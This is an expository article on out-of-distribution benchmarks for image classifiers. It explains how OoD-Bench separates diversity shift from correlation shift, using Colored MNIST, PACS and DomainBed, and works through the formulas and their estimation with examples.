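# Diversity shift and correlation shift in out-of-distribution benchmarks

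## Background: testing models on unseen domains

A machine-learning model that classifies well on data like its training data often does worse when conditions change, such as with a different hospital, camera or drawing style. Researchers who study this problem, called out-of-distribution generalization, compare training methods on benchmarks, which are public datasets with fixed rules for testing. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) argues that these benchmarks contain two different problems. Under diversity shift, a model meets feature values that it never saw in training, such as pencil lines when it was trained only on photographs. Under correlation shift, the feature values are familiar but no longer go with the same labels. A method might help with one shift but not the other, so anyone judging a claim that it makes models "robust" needs to know which shift the evidence concerns.

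### Environments and features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cows and camels to explain the difficulty. Most cow pictures show green pasture and most camel pictures show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

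The shape of the animal is a core feature, meaning it determines the label wherever the photograph was taken. The landscape is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but does not determine it. The two features are hard to tell apart in a single set of photographs because both predict the label.

A training method has more information when its data comes in separate collections. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in the first collection and 90% in the second stand on green pasture. Each collection is an environment, or domain, meaning a set of data collected under one set of conditions. The theory treats each environment as one probability distribution over inputs and labels. The link between pasture and cows varies between the countries while the link between shape and cows stays the same, which suggests that the pasture is spurious.

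Standard training throws the clue away. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it pools all the training data and looks for the predictor $f$ with the lowest average error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. No term in the formula records which environment an example came from. If the colour of the ground lowers the average error, ERM will use it.

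Domain generalization is the attempt to do better: training on several environments in order to do well on one never seen in training. Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as a worst case. Writing $R^e(f)$ for the expected error of $f$ in environment $e$, they want a predictor that makes

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

as small as possible, where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that could arise and not just those in the training data. No experiment can check that directly, so benchmarks settle for accuracy on one or a few environments that the model has not seen. And since the model gets no data at all from the test environment, not even unlabelled data, every method has to assume that something stays the same between training and test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, stress that this assumption is untestable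 and that different methods make different ones.

### Holding out one domain: PACS

The usual test holds out one domain during training, then measures the model's accuracy on it. One dataset used for this is PACS, which Li, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) because older benchmarks contained only photographs and had become too easy. PACS has 9,991 pictures of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) in four domains. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) gives the counts as 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

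A researcher trains a model on three of the four domains, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, holding out a tenth of those pictures to choose among versions of the model. The researcher then tests the chosen version on all the sketches. Repeating this with each domain as the test set gives four accuracies, and the headline score is usually their average.

When Li and colleagues did this with standard training on AlexNet, an early image network, they measured accuracies of 87.7% on photos, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54.1% on sketches. Photos were probably easiest because the network had been trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, before it was trained on PACS. Compared with training and testing within the same domain, testing on a new domain lowered accuracy by an average of 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS, an older benchmark that combines four collections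 of photographs.

The held-out-domain test has known weaknesses. *NICO++*, a later benchmark with many more domains, describes it as a compromise forced by the small number of available domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing each model on several unseen domains, and warns that information about the test domain can leak into the choice of settings even under careful rules. A simpler limitation matters more here. Moving from photos to sketches changes what a horse looks like, but a horse-shaped outline still means "horse". Failure on sketches shows that a model has trouble with unfamiliar appearance, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would do if a familiar clue started to point to the wrong label.

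### Building Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues designed a dataset for exactly that second case. They started from MNIST, a standard set of grayscale images of handwritten digits, and transformed each image as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
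3. Draw a colour code by flipping the *final* label, with a probability that depends on the environment: 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The order of the steps matters. The colour follows the final label, noise included, so in training it predicts the label better than the digit itself does. Two simple rules then have exactly known accuracies:

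| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from colour alone | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Predict from shape alone, reading every digit correctly | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The colour rule's accuracy falls to 10% because colour and label agree in only a tenth of the test images. Guessing would score 50%. The shape rule stays at 75% everywhere because step 2 flips a quarter of the labels at random, and a digit's shape doesn't show whether its label was flipped.

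Even when a model has access to both colour and shape, the most accurate rule on the training data follows colour every time, as a short calculation (not from the paper) shows. If the two training environments are pooled in equal parts, colour matches the label 85% of the time. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the examples, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. Colour is therefore right more often when the two disagree, and ERM fails here because it learns the rule that best fits the training objective, not because it optimizes poorly.

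Results from real networks roughly match the arithmetic. With standard training, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The training accuracy is slightly above the 85% that colour alone allows, which suggests that the network had also memorized some training examples. The test accuracy shows that its predictions did not always follow colour. A network trained only on grayscale versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test, close to the ceiling of 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), reached 66.9% with the colours left in. IRM adds a penalty when the best final classifier differs between environments, so it makes use of the small difference between 90% and 80%.

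Colored MNIST has red and green digits in every environment, so nothing about the test images is new to the model. In PACS, by contrast, the test images are in a style that doesn't appear in training. Colored MNIST is also an extreme and artificial case, because few real clues predict the label as reliably in training as color does here and then become so misleading at test time.

### DomainBed and the strength of standard training

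By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, most with results in which the new method performed best. They had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so the results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods under identical conditions.

The first version covered seven image datasets: PACS, VLCS, Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. It compared standard training with eight alternatives. Four of these push the network towards internal features with the same distribution in every training domain; they include CORAL, which matches means and covariances, and MMD, which uses a more general distance between distributions. The other four are IRM and three more methods: one gives more weight to domains with larger errors, one blends examples from different domains,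 and one trains the network to transfer between training domains. The experiments covered 20 random combinations of settings for each method and held-out domain. The entire study was repeated three times with fresh random choices, bringing the total to 45,900 trained networks.

They paid unusual attention to how a researcher picks the final model from those 20 attempts, because in domain generalization the obvious approach, checking on data like the test data, is off limits. DomainBed applies three rules. One picks the model with the best accuracy on spare data from the training domains. Another holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on average. The last looks at the test domain itself; Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, though it does indicate what a method could achieve with ideal tuning. Accuracies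 under the three rules were as follows, in per cent:

| How the final model is chosen | ERM, average of 7 datasets | Best method, average of 7 datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | Best method, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare data from training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 52.0 (no gain) |
| Holding out training domains | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 42.6 (MMD) |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 (IRM) |

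No method beat the average of standard training by as much as one point under any of the rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2021, in which Ye and colleagues count fourteen methods.

This is partly because standard training had become much better. It averaged 85.7% on PACS, compared with the 67.1% that Li and colleagues had measured in 2017 and a previous best of 84.5% for any method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that most of the gain came from a larger network (ResNet-50), stronger random alteration of the training images and careful tuning. They add that the specialised methods might benefit from the same improvements, and that their result does not refute earlier work.

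The Colored MNIST average of 52.0% combines very different results. DomainBed held out each of the three environments in turn, and standard training (ERM) scored 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. In the two high-scoring splits, the training data included the reversed environment, where colour matches the label only 10% of the time. The other training environment had a match rate of 80% or 90%, so colour agreed with the label in about half of the pooled examples. This made colour nearly useless, and ERM relied on shape instead. Only the split that scored 10.0% tests whether a method can resist a misleading colour, which is why Ye and colleagues later kept the reversed environment as the fixed test environment.

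On that one split, with the oracle rule, standard training reached 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM led by only 0.3 points, partly because the average includes many other results and partly because IRM did worse elsewhere. On the other six datasets, it trailed standard training by an average of about 1.8 points (calculated from the published table, which does not list this figure). This is weak evidence, because it comes from one method on one artificial dataset and the oracle rule favors methods with a sensitive setting to tune. Still, the overall average clearly hid how much IRM's results relative to standard training varied between datasets.

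### Three claims to test

Ye and colleagues set out to explain why specialised methods had looked no better than standard training. Their explanation combines three claims, and the evidence could support one without supporting the others.

1. Shifts differ in kind. Unfamiliar feature values and changed links between features and labels are distinct problems, and one can measure them separately.
2. Most common benchmarks test mainly one kind, so a score on such a benchmark carries little information about the other.
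3. Success on one kind does not carry over. Methods that beat standard training under diversity shift fail to beat it under correlation shift, and the reverse.

The first claim had a precedent in DomainBed, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remarked that in six of their seven datasets the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. The exception was Colored MNIST. If they were right, the second claim holds for their own testbed. It is harder to tell whether it holds for benchmarks made of natural photographs, because nobody specified how those images were generated and a spurious feature may go unnoticed. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies large subsets of widely used benchmarks, sometimes more than half of the test data, that behave quite differently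 from the benchmark as a whole.

The third claim does not follow from the other two. Two problems can differ in kind and still have the same solution, so only a comparison of methods on both kinds of data can test the claim. Even if true, it would not fully explain the DomainBed result. Without Colored MNIST, the best method under the first selection rule, CORAL, beats standard training by an average of about 0.3 points on the remaining six datasets (again calculated from the published table). According to Ye and colleagues' view, methods made for diversity shift should help on those six. Averaging over both kinds of shift can hide a method's strength on Colored MNIST, but it cannot explain why the gains on the other datasets were so small.

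## Telling diversity shift from correlation shift

*DecAug* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) seems to have been the first paper to use the terms "diversity shift" and "correlation shift", about six months before *OoD-Bench* (Ye and colleagues) defined them with formulas. Five of the seven people who wrote the first version of *OoD-Bench* had also worked on *DecAug*.

Bai and colleagues gave early, informal definitions of the two shifts. They used "correlation shift" for cases where labels are correlated with environments and the relation changes, as in Colored MNIST, and illustrated diversity shift with the drawing styles of PACS. They drew the two shifts as the axes of a chart and described NICO, a dataset of animals and vehicles photographed in various contexts, as a mixture of both. Contexts such as "in cage" and "in water" make the pictures diverse, but a bird is also more likely to be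 "in hand" and a dog "at home".

They gave no formula for a dataset's position on the chart. PACS and Colored MNIST are clear enough to place without one, but placing a collection of ordinary photographs is then entirely a matter of judgement. OoD-Bench calculates the position instead.

### Core features and the rest

The calculation assumes a causal model of labelled images in which two groups of hidden features produce each input $X$. The core features, $Z_1$, also determine the label $Y$. The remaining features, $Z_2$, affect how the image looks but not its label. An aeroplane is labelled "airplane" whatever its colour and whether it is on the ground or in the air, so its colour and location belong to $Z_2$. $Z_2$ includes the spurious features as well as features that don't help predict the label.

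Write $p$ for probabilities in the training environment and $q$ for probabilities in the test environment. Ye and colleagues require both environments to share the same labelling rule. Every core value $z_1$ has to occur in both, and its link to the label has to stay the same:

$$p(z_1)\,q(z_1)\neq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid z_1)=q(y\mid z_1)\ \text{ for every label } y.$$

This condition guarantees that the problem has a solution, because a predictor that uses only $Z_1$ is equally good in both environments. It also excludes many cases. For example, if one hospital labels a borderline growth malignant and another labels it benign, no single predictor can match both. Real data probably also violates the first half of the condition to some degree, since a sketched horse rarely has exactly the same outline as any photographed horse.

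The paper also describes the rule more strictly, as a function that assigns one label to each input. Colored MNIST doesn't fit that description because some of its labels are randomly flipped. It still satisfies the condition above because a digit between 5 and 9 has label 1 with 75% probability in every environment. This distinction matters for the comparison with concept shift below.

The other assumption is that there is no label shift, meaning that each label is as common in the test environment as in training. Ye and colleagues introduce it for ease of exposition, but the correlation formula needs it. Suppose colour has nothing to do with the label, and label 1 rises from 50% of the examples to 90%. The share of red digits with label 1 then also rises from 50% to 90%, and the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.4 for a feature that has no link to the label in either environment. (This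 figure and the other worked examples in this section are calculations from the formulas, not results from the paper.)

### The two formulas

The next step divides the possible values of $Z_2$ into two sets. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that have zero probability in at least one environment, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains those that occur in both:

$$\mathcal{S}=\{z_2 : p(z_2)\,q(z_2)=0\},\qquad \mathcal{T}=\{z_2 : p(z_2)\,q(z_2)\neq 0\}.$$

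Diversity shift comes from the first set:

$$d_{\text{div}}(p,q)=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}\big|p(z_2)-q(z_2)\big|\,dz_2 .$$

On $\mathcal{S}$ at least one of the two probabilities is zero, so the absolute difference equals the other one. The integral therefore adds the share of training examples whose $Z_2$ values never occur in the test environment to the share of test examples whose $Z_2$ values never occur in training. The factor ½ turns this sum into an average. If the environments have no $Z_2$ values in common, both shares are 100% and diversity shift is 1.

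Exchanging $p$ and $q$ doesn't change the diversity shift, which is slightly awkward for a measure of how hard a test is. A value of 0.25 could mean that half the test examples look new, or that half the training examples have features that never appear in the test, while no test examples look new.

Correlation shift comes from the second set:

$$d_{\text{cor}}(p,q)=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z_2)\,q(z_2)}\;\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z_2)-q(y\mid z_2)\big|\,dz_2 .$$

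The sum over $y$ measures how much the label probabilities for a given feature value differ between the two environments. It is 0 if red digits have the same mix of labels in both environments. It reaches its maximum of 2 if red digits have only label 1 in one environment and only label 0 in the other, and the factor ½ scales that maximum to 1.

The square root weights each feature value by the geometric mean of its frequencies in the two environments. Ye and colleagues include it so that rare values contribute little. They note that similar square roots occur in the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They say other formulations would be viable, and defend theirs as intuitively reasonable and numerically stable.

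The choice of a geometric mean matters because the result is small when either number is small. Suppose snow appears behind 1% of the training objects and 81% of the test objects, and its link to the label reverses completely. The background is now misleading in most of the test set, but the weight on snow is √(0.01 × 0.81) = 0.09, compared with 0.41 for an ordinary average. The low weight is defensible because a model can't have learned to rely much on a background that appeared in 1% of its training pictures, but 0.09 is rather low as a description of the test set.

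### A worked example with colour

A simplified version of Colored MNIST has two equally common labels, one training environment, and colour as the only feature in $Z_2$. Colour does not match the label in 10% of training examples and 90% of test examples.

Half the digits are red in both environments, so the weight on red is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Among red digits, the share with label 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the share with label 0 rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The two differences add up to 1.6. Green gives the same numbers, so

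$$d_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\,(0.5\times1.6+0.5\times1.6)=0.8 .$$

Both environments contain every colour, so diversity shift is 0. In this balanced set-up, correlation shift is the difference between the two disagreement rates. For example, if the rate goes from 0.1 to 0.5, correlation shift is 0.4.

Now turn half of the test digits blue, whatever their label, and leave the rest as they were. Blue never occurs in training, so it belongs to $\mathcal{S}$ and contributes ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 to diversity shift. Red and green each fall from 50% of the digits to 25%, and correlation shift becomes

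$$d_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\times2\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.25}\times1.6\approx0.57 .$$

The link between colour and label among the remaining red and green digits is exactly as misleading as before. Only the weight has changed.

If every test digit is blue, all three colours belong to $\mathcal{S}$, so diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1. $\mathcal{T}$ is empty, so correlation shift is 0. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a model that predicts from colour and guesses when the digit is blue.

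| Blue digits in the test set | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Accuracy from colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.57 | 30% |
| 99% | 0.495 | 0.08 | 49.6% |
| All | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The test sets in the last two rows are almost the same, but diversity shift doubles between them. As long as a few red and green digits remain in the test set, those colours belong to $\mathcal{T}$, and their rarity adds nothing to diversity shift. Removing the last of these digits moves the colours to $\mathcal{S}$, which adds 0.5 to diversity shift.

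The accuracy column shows that the scores do not measure difficulty. The colour-based model does worst when diversity shift is 0 and best when it is 1, because an unseen colour gives it no useful information about the label, while a reversed colour leads it to predict the wrong one. Ye and colleagues also note that the magnitudes of their measures do not indicate how hard it is to generalize.

### The built-in trade-off

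In the example, adding blue lowered correlation shift although nobody touched the red and green digits that carried it. This follows from the definitions. The label differences in the correlation formula, halved, are at most 1, and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. Hence

$$d_{\text{cor}}\;\le\;\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p\,q}\,dz_2\;\le\;\frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}(p+q)\,dz_2\;=\;1-d_{\text{div}} .$$

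The last step holds because $p$ and $q$ each add up to 1 over all values, and diversity shift already accounts for the part in $\mathcal{S}$. So each measure lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 1. For example, a dataset with a diversity shift of 0.9 cannot have a correlation shift above 0.1.

Ye and colleagues also observed the trade-off empirically. They fixed the correlation between colour and digit at 0.1 in the training environment and 0.9 in the test environment, then varied the average amount of blue mixed into the digits in each. Their estimate of correlation shift changed with the amount of blue, which they say follows from the definitions. They ran each combination only once, so the individual values are noisy.

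This seems right for a single feature. If every test digit is blue, the old link between red and label 1 can't cause errors, because no test digit is red. It is harder to defend with several features, because $z_2$ stands for all the non-core features together. Suppose each digit also has a background, and the background's agreement with the label falls from 90% in training to 10% in the test set. The background alone then has a correlation shift of 0.8. But if all the test digits are also blue, every combination of colour and background in the test set is new, so all of them belong to $\mathcal{S}$, and the pair of features scores 1 for diversity shift and 0 for correlation shift. A network can still recognise the background and predict the wrong label from it.

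A low correlation score alongside a high diversity score is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark contains no misleading features. The scores also depend on which features the measuring procedure picks up, because $Z_2$ is not given in advance. It has to be found by an environment classifier, a network trained to tell the environments apart.

### Frequency shift, a change that scores zero

A shift can also change how common a feature value is without introducing a new value or changing the feature's link to the label. For example, if 95% of the wild animal photographs in the training environment were taken in daylight and 5% at night, the test environment might have 5% in daylight and 95% at night, while each species makes up the same share of the day photographs and of the night photographs as before.

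Both kinds of light occur in both environments, so $\mathcal{S}$ is empty and diversity shift is 0. The label probabilities given the light are also the same in both, so correlation shift is 0 too. This is a frequency shift, in which a familiar feature value becomes more common or rarer while its link to the label stays the same. A model could easily fail on it, because only one training picture in twenty showed an animal at night, and those pictures had little influence on standard training.

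The model would fail because it was trained on too few dark pictures, so the problem resembles diversity shift in every respect except the score. Light would not be a misleading clue, because with only two kinds of light, the assumption of no label shift implies that light cannot predict the species. If deer were more common in the day pictures, the move to night would reduce the overall share of deer, which the assumption rules out.

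A very small difference in the training data can separate diversity shift from correlation shift. If the night pictures are removed from training altogether, diversity shift is ½ × 0.95, or about 0.48. If even one training picture in a million shows night, it drops to 0, although a model trained on either collection would behave almost identically. Diversity shift is the part of the total variation distance between the two distributions of $Z_2$ that comes from $\mathcal{S}$. The definition discards the part that comes from $\mathcal{T}$, which is 0.9 in the day-and-night example. Anyone who estimates diversity shift from data has to choose how rare a value must be to count as absent, and that choice can change the estimate a lot.

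*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) has a separate category for a closely related case, "low-data drift", in which attribute values are unevenly distributed in the training data but not in the test data. Ye and colleagues call the three shifts in that study very similar to diversity and correlation shift. This seems overstated for low-data drift, which can score zero on both under their formulas.

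All of this concerns the original formulas. In the 2025 revision, OoDBench+, Ye and colleagues replaced the formula for correlation shift. The two shifts now add up to the squared Hellinger distance between the joint distributions of label and non-core features. On a scale from 0 to 1, that distance is

$$H^2=1-\sum_{y,z_2}\sqrt{p(y,z_2)\,q(y,z_2)} .$$

Under the revised formula, the day-and-night example scores 1 − 2√(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.56. Diversity shift is still zero because both values occur in both environments, so all of this counts as correlation shift. The revision closes the gap, but it makes the name less accurate, since no correlation has changed. Oddly, the reversed colours from the worked example, with no blue, now score only 0.4, less than a change of lighting that gives no misleading cue about the label. A high correlation score under the new formula should therefore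 be checked before one concludes that a spurious feature is at work.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Diversity shift and correlation shift sound much like an older pair of terms from statistics, covariate shift and concept shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the label given the input stays the same. Under concept shift, the label given the input changes. Many researchers treat the two pairs as equivalent. *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2022), for example, gives diversity shift as another name for covariate shift and correlation shift as another name for concept shift. *NICO++* divides the problem similarly, measuring datasets with one metric for covariate shift and one for concept shift.

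Equating diversity shift with covariate shift, and correlation shift with concept shift, works in the simplest cases. A new drawing style, as in PACS, is both a diversity shift and a covariate shift. But correlation shift often differs from concept shift, because concept shift concerns the label given the full input, while correlation shift concerns the label given only $Z_2$, a hidden part of that input.

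Colored MNIST without the random label flips shows the difference between correlation shift and concept shift. The digit's shape now determines the label. A red 7 has label 1 in both the training and test environments, so the label given the full image hasn't changed and there is no concept shift. But red digits as a group still go from 90% label 1 to 10%, so correlation shift is still 0.8. In terms of the full input, the mix of images has changed. Red digits between 5 and 9 fall from 45% of the data to 5%, which is a covariate shift by the textbook definition. The same holds whenever the labelling rule is a fixed function of the input, as in the stricter version of the assumption in OoD-Bench.

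Restoring the random label flips changes the answer, because colour then carries information about the label beyond what the digit provides. This is a concept shift, because the probability of label 1 for a red 7 falls from about 96% when colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time to 25% when it disagrees 90% of the time. The distribution of images also changes, with red digits between 5 and 9 falling from 35% of the data to 15%. This agrees with *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for graph data, which builds concept shifts from spurious correlations and notes that they necessarily involve covariate shifts.

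| What changes | Described by the full input | Described by the original formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Digits appear in a new colour | Covariate shift | Diversity shift |
| A known colour becomes commoner, with the same link to the label | Covariate shift | Neither |
| The colour's link reverses, and shape settles the label | Covariate shift | Correlation shift |
| The colour's link reverses, and a quarter of the labels are random flips | Both | Correlation shift |
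| The labelling rule itself changes | Concept shift | Outside the scheme |

We should expect different things from a model in the two rows with a reversed link. When shape determines the label, one rule predicts perfectly in both environments, and a model that fails has learned the wrong one of the two available rules. With the random flips, the rule that best fits the training data follows colour, so more data from the same training environment would not help, and a method must give up some training accuracy to do well in the other environment.

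*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift. It calls correlation shift a "latent shift" because a hidden variable drives both the label and some of the features. The description of correlation shift fits the causal picture well. The description of diversity shift is hard to reconcile with the original formulas, which make diversity shift narrower than covariate shift. For example, if a familiar colour becomes more common, that is a covariate shift but not a diversity shift.

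The disagreement probably comes from how Dimitriadis and colleagues use the term "diversity shift". They work with tables of numbers, and they create diversity shift by removing a connected region from the training data and testing on it. In their example, the target is cos(X₁) × cos(X₂), so the missing region consists of values of the core features, the ones that determine the target. This doesn't fit OoD-Bench's causal account, which requires every core value to occur in both environments. Extrapolation to new core values is worth testing, but it is a different task from ignoring an unfamiliar style.

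"Correlation shift" also has more than one formal meaning. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) conditions in the opposite direction. It fixes the label frequencies and the distribution of inputs for each combination of label and spurious attribute, but lets the frequency of the attribute *within each label* change. In its example, most men in the training set have dark hair, so a model may misjudge a blond man.

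The two definitions give the same result for reversed colours but not for the wildlife photographs, where the share of pictures taken at night rises from 5% to 95% for every species. That change is a correlation shift under the 2022 definition but scores zero under the formula of Ye and colleagues. Blue digits also meet the 2022 definition if colour is treated as the spurious attribute.

*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023), which studies fairness between social groups, also looks at the frequency of an attribute given the label, where the attribute is group membership. The paper distinguishes correlation shift from concept shift, conceding only that concept shift can implicitly describe correlation shift when the input includes the group attribute. The version of Colored MNIST without random flips suggests that even this doesn't always hold, because its input includes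 the colour and yet the label given the input doesn't change.

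## Measuring the two shifts in a dataset

Ye and colleagues look for the non-core features $Z_2$ in the environment classifier, because any feature that helps it distinguish the environments must differ between them. They then apply the formulas to the classifier's internal features. This requires labelled examples from both the training and test environments, so the procedure can describe a benchmark but can't measure the shifts in a future environment that has no data yet.

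### From labelled images to two numbers

The steps, with the settings from the original paper, are as follows:

1. Balance the environments and labels. Each training batch holds 32 examples from each environment, drawn so that every label is equally likely. Otherwise the network could guess the environment from the label alone, for instance if one hospital had more tumours, and the formulas assume that there is no label shift.
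2. Train an environment classifier. One part, the feature extractor, turns an image into eight numbers. The other part receives those eight numbers and the image's label, and predicts which environment the example came from. Training lasts 2,000 steps, and the version that does best on a spare tenth of the data goes on to the next step.
3. Run every image through the feature extractor, and scale the eight features to zero mean and unit variance. The part that made the predictions has no further use.
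4. Estimate how common each combination of feature values is. Kernel density estimation places a small bell-shaped bump on every example and adds up the bumps. It gives a density $\hat p$ for the training environment, $\hat q$ for the test environment and $\hat w$ for the two together, as well as separate densities $\hat p_y$ and $\hat q_y$ for the examples with each label $y$. Density estimates get much worse as dimensions are added, which is presumably why there are only eight features.
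5. Draw random points from $\hat w$ and sort them. A point counts towards diversity shift if $\hat p$ or $\hat q$ is below $10^{-12}$ there, and towards correlation shift if both are above $5\times10^{-4}$. These thresholds stand in for "zero" and "not zero" in the definitions, because a sum of bell curves never quite reaches zero.
6. Add up what the points contribute, dividing each contribution by $\hat w$. Points come up more often where $\hat w$ is high, and the division cancels this out. The technique is called importance sampling.

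Writing $\mathcal{S}'$ and $\mathcal{T}'$ for the points that count towards diversity and correlation shift, $M$ for the number of draws (10,000) and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ for the number of labels, the estimates are

$$\hat d_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{z_i\in\mathcal{S}'}\frac{|\hat p(z_i)-\hat q(z_i)|}{\hat w(z_i)}$$

and

$$\hat d_{\text{cor}}=\frac{1}{2M|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y}\sum_{z_i\in\mathcal{T}'}\frac{1}{\hat w(z_i)}\left|\hat p_y(z_i)\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(z_i)}{\hat p(z_i)}}-\hat q_y(z_i)\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(z_i)}{\hat q(z_i)}}\right| .$$

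The second formula is the original definition of correlation shift, rearranged with Bayes' theorem. The definition uses the probability of each label given the features, which can't be estimated by counting because no two images have exactly the same eight feature values. It is easier to estimate how the features are distributed among examples with a given label. The factor $1/|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the share of each label after the balancing in step 1.

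The environment classifier receives the label because some features indicate the environment only in combination with it. In Colored MNIST, half the digits are red in every environment, so colour alone doesn't help identify where an image came from, but a red digit with label 1 is much more likely to come from training. When the classifier has the label, the feature extractor only needs to pass on colour. Otherwise, the extractor would also have to work out the digit's shape as a substitute for the label, and its features would mix the core feature with the spurious one.

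### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Ye and colleagues support the procedure with a theorem about the best possible environment classifier. With unlimited data, its accuracy cannot exceed

$$\frac12\int\max\{p(x),q(x)\}\,dx ,$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of image $x$ in the two environments. The classifier reaches this limit only if its features keep some trace of every difference. More exactly, for each image that is more common in one environment than in the other, there must be a label whose joint probability with that image's features also differs between the environments.

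This guarantee is limited, because the theorem's condition can hold even when the formulas give the wrong answer. Take Colored MNIST without the random label flips, where colour disagrees with the label in 10% of training examples and 90% of test examples. Suppose the extractor records only whether the colour matches the digit's shape. The classifier then reaches 90% accuracy, the highest possible, so the condition holds. But matching digits are half label 1 and half label 0 in both environments, so the formulas give 0 for both shifts, although the true correlation shift is 0.8. (This example and the other exact values below are calculated from the published definitions and settings, not taken from the paper's results.) A real network will probably find colour first, since it is the simpler feature, but the theorem does not require it to.

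The theorem also doesn't require the extractor to capture every feature that differs between the environments. If all the training images are photographs and all the test images are sketches, drawing style alone identifies the environment perfectly. An extractor could then ignore a misleading background without losing accuracy, and the estimate would leave the background out.

The proof also assumes one fixed label per image, which rules out the usual Colored MNIST, where labels are randomly flipped. On that dataset the theorem's limit is 70%, but a classifier that sees colour and label can get 90% right. This helps the estimate, because a feature that records only whether colour matches shape no longer does as well as colour. But the theorem, as stated, does not cover the dataset on which Ye and colleagues test their method most closely.

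### Checking the estimates on Colored MNIST

For that test they used one training environment, in which colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and varied the disagreement rate in the test environment. They averaged five runs for each rate. If colour is the only feature, the exact correlation shift is the difference between the training and test disagreement rates.

| Disagreement in the test environment | Exact value, colour only | Exact value, colour and shape together | Estimate |
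|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The correlation shift estimates are in the right order and reach zero when the true shift is zero. Estimated diversity shift is correctly 0.00 in every row. The method therefore detects the correlation shift and doesn't mistake it for diversity shift, but it underestimates its size by 10 to 20% in every row where the shift is nonzero.

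The estimates may be lower because the network's features contain shape as well as colour. The third column gives the formula's result for colour and shape together, with the usual 25% of labels flipped, and it agrees with the estimates to within 0.02. Shape adds nothing to an environment classifier that already has colour and label, so training doesn't push the network to extract shape or to remove it. The agreement doesn't prove that the features contain shape, because smoothing the densities could also lower the estimates.

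Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the extracted features may include core ones, but argue that these do no harm. A core feature occurs in both environments with the same link to the label, so it should add almost nothing to either sum. This would be right if each feature had its own sum, but the procedure treats all eight numbers as one combined value, so a core feature can change what the others contribute. Without the label flips, for example, the label depends on colour and shape together in the same way in both environments, so the correlation shift of the combined value is exactly 0, however misleading the colour.

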